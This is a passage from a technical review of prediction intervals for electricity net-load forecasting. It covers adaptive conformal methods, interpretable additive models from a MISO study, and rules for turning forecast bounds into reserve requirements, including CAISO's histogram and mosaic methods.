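Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters, using the hourly load forecast that New York's system operator publishes each morning for the next day. They expressed each error as a percentage of the forecast and made a separate daily series for each hour of the day. They settled the design on data from 2005 to 2013, then applied it once, at a nominal level of 90%, to 111,010 hours between January 2014 and August 2026.

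The two methods compared both use two consecutive blocks of past days. The later block ends two days before the day being forecast, because the errors for more recent days are incomplete when the forecast comes out.

- The constant-width method takes the median error in the earlier block as its centre, then measures how far each error in the later block was from that centre. With 730 days in the later block, the margin is the 658th smallest distance. The width for a given hour is a constant percentage of the forecast, apart from small changes as the blocks move forward each day.
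- The regression method is conformalized quantile regression. It fits the 5% and 95% quantiles on the earlier block, with the forecast load and the time of year as inputs, and corrects them with scores from the later block.

With 730-day blocks, each method covered 89.5% of the outcomes. Split conformal prediction therefore came within half a percentage point of its target, even though the errors were far from independent. All 264 hourly series, for the state and ten areas within it, had the long-lasting correlation that earlier theory did not handle well. Blocks of one year and four years gave coverage between 88.6% and 89.9%.

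Coverage for the constant-width method was 83.3% in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019. In 2016, load was outside the interval in about one hour in six, rather than the one in ten the operator would have expected. A long record is slow to reflect changes in the size of errors. If errors suddenly grow, the larger ones take a year to make up half of a 730-day block.

The average widths, as a percentage of the forecast, were nearly the same:

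| Days in each block | Constant-width method | Regression method |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 5.86% | 6.01% |
| 730 | 5.81% | 5.86% |
| 1,461 | 5.90% | 5.96% |

With 730-day blocks, the constant-width intervals averaged 1,017 MW from lower to upper bound. Zhai and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the constant width that would have given exactly 90% coverage for each hour, and it averaged 1,036 MW. A forecaster who knew the typical error perfectly could not have done much better with a constant width.

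This result supports the use of past errors, because a regression on load and season did not narrow the intervals on average once each hour had its own record. It is a weak test of modelling, however, because the regression had no temperature, cloud or wind forecast. Load also varies less with the weather than net load does in a grid with a lot of solar power. The coverage figures pool all 24 hours, so they don't establish that the intervals reached their intended coverage in each hour.

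### Adjusting the level after each miss

A forecaster who sees coverage slipping would naturally widen the intervals. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes this automatic. Instead of always using α to choose the margin, the forecaster uses a working level α(t) and updates it after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, and γ is the step size. With α at 0.10 and γ at 0.02, a miss moves the working level from 0.10 to 0.082, and a hit moves it to 0.102. With 730 past errors, that miss would change the margin from the 658th smallest error to the 672nd. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stops drifting only when misses make up 10% of outcomes.

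This gives a guarantee that needs no exchangeability at all. If the working level falls below zero, the rule makes the interval infinite, so the next outcome can't miss and the level rises again. If it goes above one, the interval is empty, every outcome is a miss, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T outcomes gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

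where α₁ is the starting level. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero whatever the data do.

The limit on the gap between the miss rate and its target can shrink slowly. With the numbers above, it is 46/T, so for a single clock hour with one update a day, the miss rate could be 12.6 percentage points from its target after a year and 1.3 points after ten years. These are worst cases, and Gibbs and Candès found much better results in a test on stock market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ones kept two-year coverage near 90%. Gibbs and Candès plotted four stocks chosen because the fixed level had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

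The forecaster has to choose the step size γ. A large step adjusts the intervals quickly after a change but makes their width jump about, and a very small one barely changes them. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005.

### Meeting the average with useless intervals

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the original one because coverage holds only on average over the whole run of outcomes. Huang and Qiu (2025) point out in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* that a method that issues an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty one the other 10% has exactly 90% coverage, even though its intervals are useless.

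A milder version could easily go unnoticed in a control room. Average coverage is also 90% if the intervals always contain net load in 21 hours of the day but only 20% of the time during the three-hour evening climb. A separate working level for each hour would fix that, but the misses could still cluster in particular seasons. An 8 p.m. interval with 36 misses in a year has 90% coverage even if all the misses fall on the 36 hottest days.

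Cho and Matteson (2026) measured how much misses bunch together in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*. They took forecasts of New York electricity demand from three pretrained models, built 80% intervals in several ways and calculated coverage in every run of 100 consecutive forecasts. Adaptive conformal inference had overall coverage of 79% to 80%, but its coverage within the runs of 100 was typically 15 to 18 percentage points away from 80%. If the misses were independent, the typical gap would be about 4 points.

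The models' own intervals had worse overall coverage, between 66% and 79%, but their coverage was steadier. Their typical gap was 8 to 17 points, smaller than the adaptive method's for every model and lead time. Here, using past errors to correct average coverage made coverage less even. The step size may be part of the reason. At γ = 0.005 and a target of 80%, a miss lowers the working level by only 0.004, so going from 0.20 to 0.10 would take 25 misses in a row. Cho and Matteson tried other step sizes, but none consistently came close to the steadiness of their own method.

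### What the later methods change

That method responds to the size of an error, which adaptive conformal inference ignores. A miss by 10 MW and a miss by 2,000 MW change the working level equally. Cho and Matteson divide each error by the spread the forecasting model predicted, then use the result, e, to update a scale factor s:

s²(t) = ω + a·e²(t−1) + b·s²(t−1)

The constants ω, a and b come from past data. A large error immediately raises the next scale factor, and the effect fades as smaller errors follow. On the New York data, the typical gap within runs of 100 fell to between 5 and 9 points, and the median interval was 10% to 23% narrower than with adaptive conformal inference. However, the method relies on an assumption about how volatility behaves, and conformal methods were meant to avoid relying on a model in this way. The correction also weakens at longer lead times.

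Two older methods change the record of errors itself. EnbPI (2021) averages models trained on resampled data and keeps replacing the oldest errors with new ones. SPCI (2023) fits another model to predict the next error's quantiles from recent errors, so it can widen the interval when errors have been growing. In Cho and Matteson's New York test, SPCI was usually steadier than adaptive conformal inference, but its overall coverage was only 70% to 78%.

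Conformal PID control, also from 2023, borrows from the controllers that regulate temperature or speed in industrial equipment. It adjusts the margin directly, in megawatts, as the sum of three parts. One responds to the latest hit or miss, one responds to the accumulated excess of misses, and one forecasts the size of the next error. The forecaster has to choose several settings, and *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverage is little help in choosing them. On one simulated series, 343 versions of the controller all had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, but their average widths differed noticeably.

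Liu and colleagues run all the versions together and give more weight to those whose intervals have recently been narrow without missing too often. Their combined interval had an average width of 0.352, about 2% narrower than the 0.360 from the standard settings. The best adequate version chosen in hindsight averaged 0.348. In a simulation with abrupt shifts, however, the combined method's lowest coverage over any 500 outcomes averaged 87.3%, compared with 88.8% for the standard controller.

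Under these feedback rules, the interval tends to keep shrinking until an outcome falls outside it, then widen again. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (Du, Luo and Aickelin, 2026) damps these swings by adding a second signal based on the ordinary conformal margin from recent errors. In exchange, its proof allows long-run coverage to differ from the target by a constant amount that never shrinks to zero.

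A forecast that is always too low or too high makes prediction intervals wider than necessary. In *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lade, J. and Kumar (2026) simulated a series that jumped by 5 units after the model's training ended, leaving its forecasts about 4 units off on average. Adaptive conformal inference needed intervals 8.67 units wide to keep 90% coverage, because it widened both sides to cover errors on one side. Shifting the centre of the intervals by a running average of recent errors cut the width to 5.50 units.

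On real data, however, the correction made interval scores 6% to 15% worse for household electricity use, weather and transformer temperature. Lade and colleagues had added no artificial jump to those series, so the running average was probably following noise. The New York intervals use a slower version of this correction, with the median error over a year or more as their centre.

### Feedback that arrives two days late

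All these feedback rules work best when the forecaster learns each outcome before issuing the next interval, which isn't possible in day-ahead forecasting. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the forecaster has to issue an interval for 8 p.m. on Wednesday, and the latest 8 p.m. outcome available is Monday's. Forecasts with different lead times also have different errors, so Wang and Girolimetto's software keeps a separate record for each lead time and uses an error only after the outcome is known.

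A delay before outcomes arrive has little effect on long-run coverage. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves this for a rule that moves two fitted quantile bounds by the same amount. A delay of τ steps adds τ/T to the limit on how far the miss rate can be from its target after T outcomes. For a single clock hour, which has one outcome a day, a two-day delay adds 2/365 after a year, or about half a percentage point. Huang and Qiu prove a similar result for a rule that adjusts an error size predicted by a neural network.

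Adaptive conformal inference needs more care when outcomes arrive late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies a version in which each working level is updated from the one τ steps earlier, and shows that it splits into τ separate sequences. An hourly series with a 24-step delay would have one sequence for each clock hour. For the 8 p.m. series with its two-day delay, Monday's outcome would change Wednesday's level and Tuesday's would change Thursday's, and neither sequence would affect the other. The paper proves a long-run coverage bound for this version. Wang and Girolimetto use a different version, in which each level is updated from the latest one, and say that it has no established guarantee for forecasts more than one step ahead.

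Whether old feedback is still useful depends on how long the pattern in the errors lasts. El Halabi and Brandt divide the feedback delay by the time the pattern takes to fade. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, and less well when only their volatility was correlated. New York's load errors stay correlated for a long time, which suggests that an error from two days ago still carries some information.

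A sudden change is harder to handle. Suppose a heat wave starts on Monday, and net load exceeds the 8 p.m. interval on both Monday and Tuesday. The forecaster issued both intervals before learning of either miss. With the settings used earlier, and with each update starting from the latest level, Monday's miss lowers the level to 0.082 for Wednesday, and Tuesday's lowers it to 0.064 for Thursday. The forecaster issues Thursday's interval on Wednesday morning, before anyone can tell whether Wednesday's wider interval was enough. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this risk of overshooting, which arises because the forecaster issues several intervals before seeing the effect of a correction. An operator who read the weather forecast on Sunday morning could have allowed for the heat two days before the feedback rule made its first adjustment.

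## The case for showing bounds inside a forecast the operator can take apart

Operators adjust forecasts by hand to correct a model's known biases and to account for events it has no input for, sometimes under stress and with little time. People who want operators to read the bounds argue that, to make these adjustments, operators need to know how uncertain the forecast is for a given hour and why.

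What the operator should do depends on why the interval is wide. If it is wide because tomorrow's cloud is hard to predict, a later weather forecast may narrow it. If it is wide because tomorrow is an unusual holiday, waiting won't help, and the operator may as well buy the reserve now. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts in general: control room operators need to know why tomorrow's forecast is low before they commit reserves, while a regulator mainly wants assurance that the model behaves sensibly.

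The other argument for a forecast that operators can take apart is trust. In *Additive Covariance Matrix Models*, Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues (2022) describe the energy industry as conservative because it has to maintain the power supply, and they expect it to adopt only methods that people trust. They consider interpretability most important when a model has to extrapolate, as in extreme temperatures, which is also when past errors are least informative.

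### The MISO study

The fullest version of this case comes from a study with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which serves about 42 million people in 15 US states. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, list three things an operator needs in order to adjust a forecast confidently, or to leave it alone:

- a simple model that people can understand intuitively
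- a clear account of how much each input changes the forecast in the current situation
- a probabilistic forecast that measures the uncertainty of that situation

Two of the authors work for MISO, but the paper supports the list with earlier publications and doesn't report a survey of operators.

Their model forecasts net load as a sum of five components:

- **Trend:** a line for slow changes in load.
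- **Seasonality:** smooth daily, weekly and yearly curves, with separate daily curves for summer and winter.
- **Recent load:** a neural network that takes the last 15 days as input.
- **Temperature:** a second neural network that takes the temperature forecast as input.
- **Holidays:** an offset for each US holiday.

The software fits all five components together and uses quantile regression for the bounds. The recent-load component is a network with four hidden layers, so "simple" does not describe it well. An operator can see how many megawatts it adds to the forecast, but not how it computes that number.

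The data are hourly net loads from January 2018 to September 2021 for the 37 utility zones in MISO's territory. For one small, anonymous utility, Triebe and colleagues also had the load at each node, a point where the grid feeds a local area. About 100 nodes remained after they cleaned the data. They fitted the models on 2018 to 2020 and tested them on the first nine months of 2021. Following MISO's practice, they scored the forecast made at 2 p.m. for the 24 hours of the next day.

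| Method | Average error (MW) | Average error (% of load) | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the load from 48 hours earlier | 189.8 | 9.46 | 1.00 |
| ARIMA, a classical linear model | 155.5 | 7.35 | 0.77 |
| Averaging the three most similar past cases | 114.3 | 5.76 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost, a sum of many small decision trees | 108.6 | 5.53 | 0.59 |
| Additive model | 78.2 | 4.21 | 0.58 |

The scaled error divides each method's error by that of the first method in the table. Triebe and colleagues emphasize that their model's percentage error is 24% lower than XGBoost's, but the two models' scaled errors are almost equal. For the median utility, XGBoost's scaled error is slightly lower, at 0.54 compared with 0.56 for their model.

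These figures are hard to reconcile. The additive model's percentage error is 45% of the repetition method's, so its scaled error should be near 0.45, but it is 0.58. XGBoost's figures agree, at 58% and 0.59. Triebe and colleagues report that their model helps most in utilities with large errors, which could explain a gap in megawatts but hardly one in percentages. The safer conclusion is that the additive model was about as accurate as XGBoost, and perhaps considerably better. Even this suggests that an operator doesn't have to give up accuracy to get a forecast in separate parts.

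The node forecasts give a second way to take the forecast apart. When Triebe and colleagues split the utility's forecast among its nodes by their historical shares, the scaled error was 2.06, about twice the error of repeating old values. Forecasting each node directly reduced it to 0.86. Adding the node forecasts together also slightly reduced the average error for the whole utility, from 13.09 MW to 12.75 MW. Sorting the nodes into three groups with similar load patterns and fitting a model to each group reduced that average error further, to 11.92 MW.

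### How an operator would use it

Triebe and colleagues illustrate the display with one week in June for an anonymous utility. The top panel plots the forecast, the actual load and a 98% prediction interval. Below it, each component has its own line, with the temperature forecast at the bottom. On days that reach 100 °F (38 °C), the temperature component adds a lot of load in the afternoon. Friday's load is lower than expected, and the recent-load component carries part of that shortfall into Saturday. An operator who knew that Friday was low because of a one-day factory closure could remove that carryover from Saturday's forecast.

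In their hurricane example, some nodes have no connection to the grid after the storm, and the operator needs to subtract the load at those nodes from the regional forecast. With a forecast for each node, the operator can multiply the affected ones by a factor between zero and one, and the software then adds up all the node forecasts. If the regional forecast is 3,000 MW and the disconnected nodes account for 400 MW of it, the new forecast is 2,600 MW. The operator could also subtract the same 400 MW from a regional forecast made by a different system.

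In the lockdown example, people stop commuting, which should change the difference between weekdays and weekends a lot but leave the effect of temperature on load roughly the same. The operator can therefore adjust the weekly component and leave the others alone. Weekday load would rise at nodes in residential areas and fall at nodes in commercial districts, so the operator could adjust the weekly component in opposite directions for the two groups, using recent errors at each node to decide by how much.

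Software can also make this kind of adjustment. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) uses an additive load model that adapts as new load data arrive, an approach that won a competition on forecasting load after the pandemic began. An operator who understands the cause can act before those data arrive. However, MISO's lockdown example only describes what an operator might do, while the competition measured how well the adaptive approach performed.

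### What the study leaves unproved

Triebe and colleagues never report how often load fell inside the 98% interval. The last appendix gives the minimum, quartiles, median, maximum and mean of each error measure across utilities and nodes, but these all measure the point forecast, and none gives the width or pinball loss of the bounds. The plotted week has 168 hours. A correct 98% interval would miss about three of them and a correct 95% interval about eight, so one week is too little data to tell the two apart reliably.

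Average coverage could easily have been checked on the test data. Nine months contain 6,552 hours, so a correct interval would have missed about 131 of them for each utility. Coverage at a particular hour is harder to check, because 273 evenings at 8 p.m. should produce only five or six misses. *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*, published in 2017, had already compared nominal with measured coverage for additive quantile models at 50%, 75% and 95%.

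The study also has no trial with operators. Its abstract promises adjustments with "unprecedented confidence and accuracy," but nobody used the system to adjust a forecast and then compared the result with the outcome. The hurricane and lockdown cases make it plausible that a knowledgeable operator would do better. It is just as possible that operators would change a familiar component too much and make the forecast worse, in which case greater confidence would be a drawback.

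The design also has a gap, because its examples explain how to change the forecast but not its bounds. After the hurricane, an operator could move both bounds down by 400 MW, but the interval would still include uncertainty about disconnected customers and leave out uncertainty about when they will reconnect.

The operator also cannot get a regional interval by adding up the nodes' intervals. Suppose 100 nodes have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. Each needs a margin of 1.16 MW for a 98% interval, and these margins add up to 116 MW. Because many errors cancel, the regional total needs a margin of only 11.6 MW. If all the errors moved together, 116 MW would be right. Triebe and colleagues show a Friday when the regional error fell around noon while the node errors grew, because one large node's error had changed direction. They leave measuring this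 kind of hidden uncertainty to future work.

### What would make a bound interpretable

The component lines add up to the point forecast, so they show why tomorrow's load should be high. They don't show why the interval is wide, because a large component can be predictable and a small one very uncertain. To interpret a bound as easily as the forecast, the operator would need four more things.

The display could show the interval's level as a frequency, so that the operator doesn't have to work out what "98%" means in practice. Load should be outside a 98% interval in about one hour in 50, and above the upper bound in about one hour in 100, or 88 hours a year. The display should also show whether that frequency applies to all hours or to hours like the current one.

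**A width traceable to causes.** For example, the display could explain that the interval is 1,100 MW wider than usual, mostly because of cloud.

**The display can include a record of past misses at the same hour.** In a plot of solar forecasts, Gangwar and colleagues circle the outcomes that fell outside the interval, and a control room display could easily do the same. The record has to use the bounds the operator saw at the time, not bounds recalculated later with better information. A 90% interval is more useful for this than a 98% one. Over 90 evenings, a 90% interval should miss about nine times, but a 98% interval should miss only about twice, which is too few to judge by.

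The bounds should agree with the point forecast and with physical limits. If the official forecast is 27,500 MW and a separate model's interval runs from 24,000 to 27,000 MW, the operator can't use both. Triebe and colleagues fit the forecast and the bounds together partly for this reason, and accept that doing so may reduce accuracy somewhat. When the operator changes the forecast, the bounds should change too. An interval that allows solar output at midnight would give the operator good reason to distrust the rest of the display.

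### Building the causes into the width

A forecaster can also build the interval's width from components, so the operator can trace it. If an additive model has separate components for each bound, the width is the sum of the differences between matching components. For example, if temperature adds 900 MW to the upper bound and 600 MW to the lower one, it accounts for 300 MW of the width. If the forecaster later widens the interval to correct its coverage, the breakdown can list that correction separately.

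Gioia and colleagues apply the same idea to the variance of net load in the 14 regions of Great Britain's grid. They model the logarithm of the variance as a sum of effects, so each effect multiplies the variance. If the usual standard deviation is 200 MW, and strong wind adds 0.8 to the log variance while rain adds 0.2, the standard deviation becomes 200 × e^0.5, or about 330 MW. Their software selected wind speed as an influence on variability in Scotland, which has many wind farms, and sunlight in the south of England, which has most of the solar panels.

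They also tested the model on Storm Hector, which crossed Britain in June 2018. When they raised the wind and rain forecasts by 25%, the predicted variability in Scotland increased, and Scotland's errors became more strongly correlated with those elsewhere. An operator could run the same test before a storm to see how much the width of the bounds would change if the weather forecast were wrong.

However, an additive model can still be too complicated to read. Gioia and colleagues' model has 105 parameters for variances and correlations alone, and most of its variances describe what remains after accounting for other regions. They use summary plots to interpret it. In *Scalable Fitting Methods for Multivariate Gaussian Additive Models*, a 2025 paper on 24 hourly loads, one version of the model forecast best with 40 to 60 effects. An operator with ten minutes to decide would need a display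 that showed only the few largest effects.

The width of the bounds may not be enough on its own, either. In *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026) studied hourly Spanish prices from 2020 to 2024. Their forecasts were best, especially for extreme prices, when demand, renewable output and season could affect the shape of the distribution as well as its centre and spread. When the upper bound is much further from the forecast than the lower one, an operator worried about a shortage needs an explanation of the upper bound.

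### Explaining the width of any interval

Feature attribution is the alternative for models that aren't additive. It divides a model's output among its inputs, usually with Shapley values, which were developed to divide a payoff among people who earned it together. Forecasters already use them for point forecasts. For example, *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses them to explain to operators the forecasts from a combination of neural networks.

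*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to conformal prediction intervals. The method refits the model on every subset of the inputs and records the interval width each time. An input's share is the average change in width from adding it, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Here is a made-up example for one evening, with three inputs:

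| Inputs available to the model | Width of the interval (MW) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Temperature | 1,300 |
| Cloud | 1,600 |
| Wind | 900 |
| Temperature and cloud | 2,200 |
| Temperature and wind | 1,200 |
| Cloud and wind | 1,500 |
| All three | 2,100 |

Temperature widens the bounds by 300 MW if it is added before cloud and by 600 MW if it is added after. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so temperature's share is the average, 450 MW. The same calculation gives 750 MW for cloud and −100 MW for wind. The shares add up to 1,100 MW, the difference between tonight's width of 2,100 MW and the baseline of 1,000 MW. The operator could read: "1,100 MW wider than the baseline: cloud +750, temperature +450, wind −100."

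That answer depends partly on a convention for splitting the width that inputs add jointly. Temperature and cloud add 300 and 600 MW separately but 1,200 MW together, and Shapley values split the extra 300 MW equally, giving shares of 450 and 750 MW. Il Idrissi and colleagues also test a version that splits it in proportion to the width each input adds alone, which would make the shares 434 and 766 MW. They suggest trusting the ranking more when both versions agree. The shares also don't predict how much the interval would narrow without an input. Without cloud, it would be 900 MW narrower, which is more than cloud's Shapley share of 750 MW.

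Fitting a model for every subset takes a lot of computing. Three inputs need only eight fits, but a bicycle rental dataset with 12 inputs needed 4,096. Sampling some of the orders made the calculation about ten times faster in one test with 16 inputs. The method can also divide up the upper bound instead of the width. It isn't useful for a constant-width interval, because the explanation would be the same every hour.

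Another method takes less computation because it needs only one model. In the 2025 conference paper *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues add a variance output to a neural network and apply an ordinary explanation method to that output. They tested this on artificial data with 75 inputs, only five of which affected the size of the errors. Averaged over the test cases, the Shapley version found all five. For individual cases, which are what an operator looks at, it identified 85% of these inputs when the errors followed a simple pattern and 70% when the pattern was complicated. An earlier method that explains a separate model of the errors identified 59% and 49%.

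Those results came from 32,000 training examples. On a dataset of 1,599 wines, adding noise to the inputs each method rated most important barely affected how well the predicted variance tracked the errors, so the explanations were close to useless. Two years of forecasts for 8 p.m. contain only 730 examples, so a forecaster would probably have to fit one model to all hours before trusting its explanation of any single hour.

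### Explanations that cover the whole day

In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) explain the uncertainty of a whole day's forecast. They divided the day's bicycle rentals into eight two-hour blocks and attributed the uncertainty in each block to inputs such as the 6 a.m. weather. On one working day, low morning humidity reduced the uncertainty in nearly every daytime block.

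Across all the test days, whether a day was a working day strongly affected its forecast but had little effect on its overall uncertainty. Morning temperature and humidity showed the reverse pattern. This is direct evidence that an operator can't use the components of a point forecast to guess why the interval is wide.

The method measures uncertainty as entropy, in nats, which would mean nothing to most operators. For a single block with a normal distribution, nats are easy to convert to interval width. A contribution of φ multiplies the standard deviation by e^φ, so an input that adds 0.4 nats makes the interval about 49% wider.

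An input can also change how errors in different hours move together without changing the width of the bounds in any hour. An explanation calculated hour by hour would give that input no share, even though a run of shortages drains a battery faster than the same shortages spread over a week. Koenen and colleagues therefore calculate a separate share for this effect. They compared two forecasting models on hourly electricity loads and found that the effect was much larger in one, although the two were almost equally accurate. Different ways of estimating the effect also disagreed for the newer model, Chronos. The explanation therefore describes the model, so an operator can get different explanations from two good models of the same grid.

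Most of these methods may miss uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data, for instance at a temperature the data doesn't include. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) addresses this with an additive model in which the uncertainties of the components add up to the total, so the user can see which input is unfamiliar. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) uses the disagreement among several neural networks as the measure of uncertainty and traces it to inputs and pairs of inputs. For a record heat wave, an operator would want one of these methods alongside the usual explanation.

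### Do additive models miss too much?

Critics of additive models object that inputs often interact. Triebe and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of their weekly component, a fixed offset that is wrong if temperature affects load differently on weekdays and weekends. Suppose a hot day adds 800 MW on weekdays but 500 MW at weekends, and one day in five is hot. An additive model fitted by least squares would forecast about 69 MW too little on hot weekdays and 171 MW too much on hot weekends.

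They reply that a model can handle such cases only with special terms for particular situations or with a black box, and that either would make it too hard for operators to interpret. The results in the table partly support them, since XGBoost can represent combinations freely and still had no clear advantage. But those results are for the point forecast, and combinations may matter more for the bounds. A model that simply adds a cloud effect to an hour effect would widen the interval by as many megawatts at midnight as at noon.

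Modelling the logarithm of the variance solves much of that problem. If the standard deviation doubles under cloud, it rises from 400 to 800 MW at noon but only from 50 to 100 MW at midnight, and the operator still reads a single cloud effect.

The reply also overstates the choice between simple and opaque models. Triebe and colleagues' own model has different daily curves for summer and winter, so it combines hour and season. The adaptive load model that won the post-pandemic competition includes a joint effect of trend and temperature. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, from 2025, goes further. It uses a separate small network for each selected pair of inputs, and its outputs can represent the spread as well as the mean. An operator can view each pair's effect as a chart. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, though, so the forecaster would have to choose the few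 that matter, such as hour with cloud and weekday with temperature.

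## The case for turning the bound into a reserve requirement by rule

However well a display explains the bounds, someone still has to decide how many megawatts to hold in reserve. People who favour a fixed rule think this decision is the only reason to calculate a bound. They want the organisation that runs the grid to choose in advance how to calculate the reserve requirement from the bound, and to use the same calculation every hour, so that the amount of reserve doesn't depend on who is on shift.

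Supporters of a rule also argue that it would help the power companies that must supply reserve. Reserve costs money, so these companies want to know roughly how much they will need. With a written rule, they can estimate tomorrow's requirement themselves, and an outsider can recalculate past requirements to check for mistakes. Neither is possible when an operator adds 500 MW because the evening looks risky.

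### Choosing the level from the costs

The rule must specify a probability level for the bound, which can be chosen from the costs of holding too much or too little reserve. Suppose each megawatt of unneeded reserve costs h for the hour and each megawatt of shortage costs s. If the operator holds a margin R above the point forecast and net load exceeds the forecast by X, the cost is h(R − X) when R ≥ X and s(X − R) otherwise.

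Now suppose the operator considers holding one more megawatt. Let F(R) be the probability that X is at or below R. With probability F(R), the margin was already enough and the extra megawatt wastes h. With probability 1 − F(R), it reduces a shortage and saves s. Adding megawatts pays as long as s(1 − F(R)) is greater than hF(R), so the cheapest margin is the one where

F(R) = s / (s + h)

The operator should hold reserve up to the τ = s/(s + h) quantile of the forecast error. The operator's cost is pinball loss in dollars, so a forecaster who fits that quantile also minimizes the operator's average cost.

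In a made-up example, an unneeded megawatt of reserve costs $25 and a missing one costs $475, which gives a level of 475/(475 + 25) = 95%. The evening forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 300 MW.

| Margin | Chance of a shortage | Average unused reserve | Average shortage | Average cost for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 50% | 120 MW | 120 MW | $59,800 |
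| 300 MW | 16% | 325 MW | 25 MW | $20,000 |
| 494 MW | 5% | 500 MW | 6.3 MW | $15,500 |
| 600 MW | 2.3% | 603 MW | 2.5 MW | $16,300 |
| 900 MW | 0.1% | 900 MW | 0.1 MW | $22,600 |

The rule keeps the level at 95% all day, so the reserve requirement rises and falls with the uncertainty. In a calm hour with a standard deviation of 100 MW, the requirement is only 165 MW, at an average cost of about $5,200. Keeping the evening's 494 MW in that hour would cost about $12,300.

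The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a chosen bound. An operator who uses a 95% upper bound is acting as if a missing megawatt costs 19 times as much as an unneeded one. At 50% the ratio is 1, at 97.5% it is 39, and at 99% it is 99.

The shortage cost is the hard one to estimate. Running out of one kind of reserve rarely means a blackout, because the operator can usually call on other reserves or buy imports at a high price. If every missing megawatt cut off customers, at a cost of $10,000 each, the level would be 99.75%. To set such a bound, a forecaster would need about 400 past errors for that clock hour alone, and may not have that many.

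The price of reserve also changes from hour to hour, and a fixed requirement does not adjust for this. A market can adjust by using a demand curve, which values each additional megawatt at the probability that it will be needed times the cost of not having it. In the example, the 300th megawatt is worth about 16% of $475, or $75, and the 600th is worth about $11, so the market would buy roughly 300 MW at a price of $75 and 600 MW at $11. *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (Jeong, 2023) lists three existing or planned Californian products that use such a curve. If the probabilities behind the curve are wrong, the market buys the wrong amount at every price.

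### California's two methods

California has used both past errors and a model's bounds to set the requirement for its flexible ramping product. This product is spare capacity that the real-time market reserves in case net load departs from the latest forecast in the next few minutes. The same calculation feeds an hourly test in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, where grid areas across the western United States trade power in real time. The test checks that each area has enough capacity of its own before it relies on the others.

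Until February 2023, CAISO used what it calls the histogram method:

1. It compared the net load forecast for each past quarter-hour with the three later five-minute forecasts for the same period, and recorded the largest and smallest differences.
2. It collected these differences for the same hour of the day over the previous 40 weekdays or, for a weekend, the previous 20 weekend days.
3. It took the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the collection as the downward and upward requirements.

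The method gives a calm evening and a windy one the same margin if they fall in the same week. Market participants asked for something that used the weather forecast, and on February 1, 2023 CAISO switched to "mosaic" quantile regression:

1. Using the previous 180 days, the software fits three quantile regressions for each grid area and hour, with weekdays separate from weekends and holidays. They predict an extreme error in load, solar output and wind output from the forecast of the same quantity. Each is a curve of the form aX² + bX + c, where X is the forecast.
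2. It combines the three predictions into one number, the mosaic variable. This is the histogram value for net load, plus the amount by which each prediction differs from the histogram value for load, solar or wind.
3. It fits another quantile regression, again with a squared term, that predicts the extreme net load error from the mosaic variable.
4. It puts the current load, solar and wind forecasts through the fitted equations to get the requirement.
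5. It caps the result at limits drawn from past errors, and doesn't let an upward requirement fall below zero.

Suppose the 97.5% point of past net load errors for an evening hour is 1,500 MW, and the separate histogram extremes are 900 MW of extra load, 500 MW of missing solar and 700 MW of missing wind. For tonight, the three regressions predict 1,100, 300 and 1,000 MW, respectively. Adding the differences between these predictions and the histogram extremes to the net load figure gives the mosaic variable, M, which is 1,500 + 200 − 200 + 300 = 1,800 MW. If the last regression is 300 + 0.6M + 0.0001M², the upward requirement is 1,704 MW. On an evening when all three predictions matched the histogram extremes, it would be 1,425 MW.

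The histogram values in step 2 don't affect the reserve requirements. They are the same for every day in the sample, so they only shift M by a constant, and the last regression absorbs the shift in its coefficients. Jeong removed them and got the same requirements.

### The market monitor's review

Jeong, who works for CAISO's market monitor, rebuilt the mosaic method from its written specification and tested it on February to September 2023. Only 35% of the coefficients for the quarter-hour product were statistically different from zero. For the rest, there was too little evidence to conclude that the forecast was related to the extreme errors. When that relationship is weak, a quantile regression gives roughly the plain percentile of past errors. Consistent with this, the mosaic requirements resembled the histogram ones, with a correlation of 0.75.

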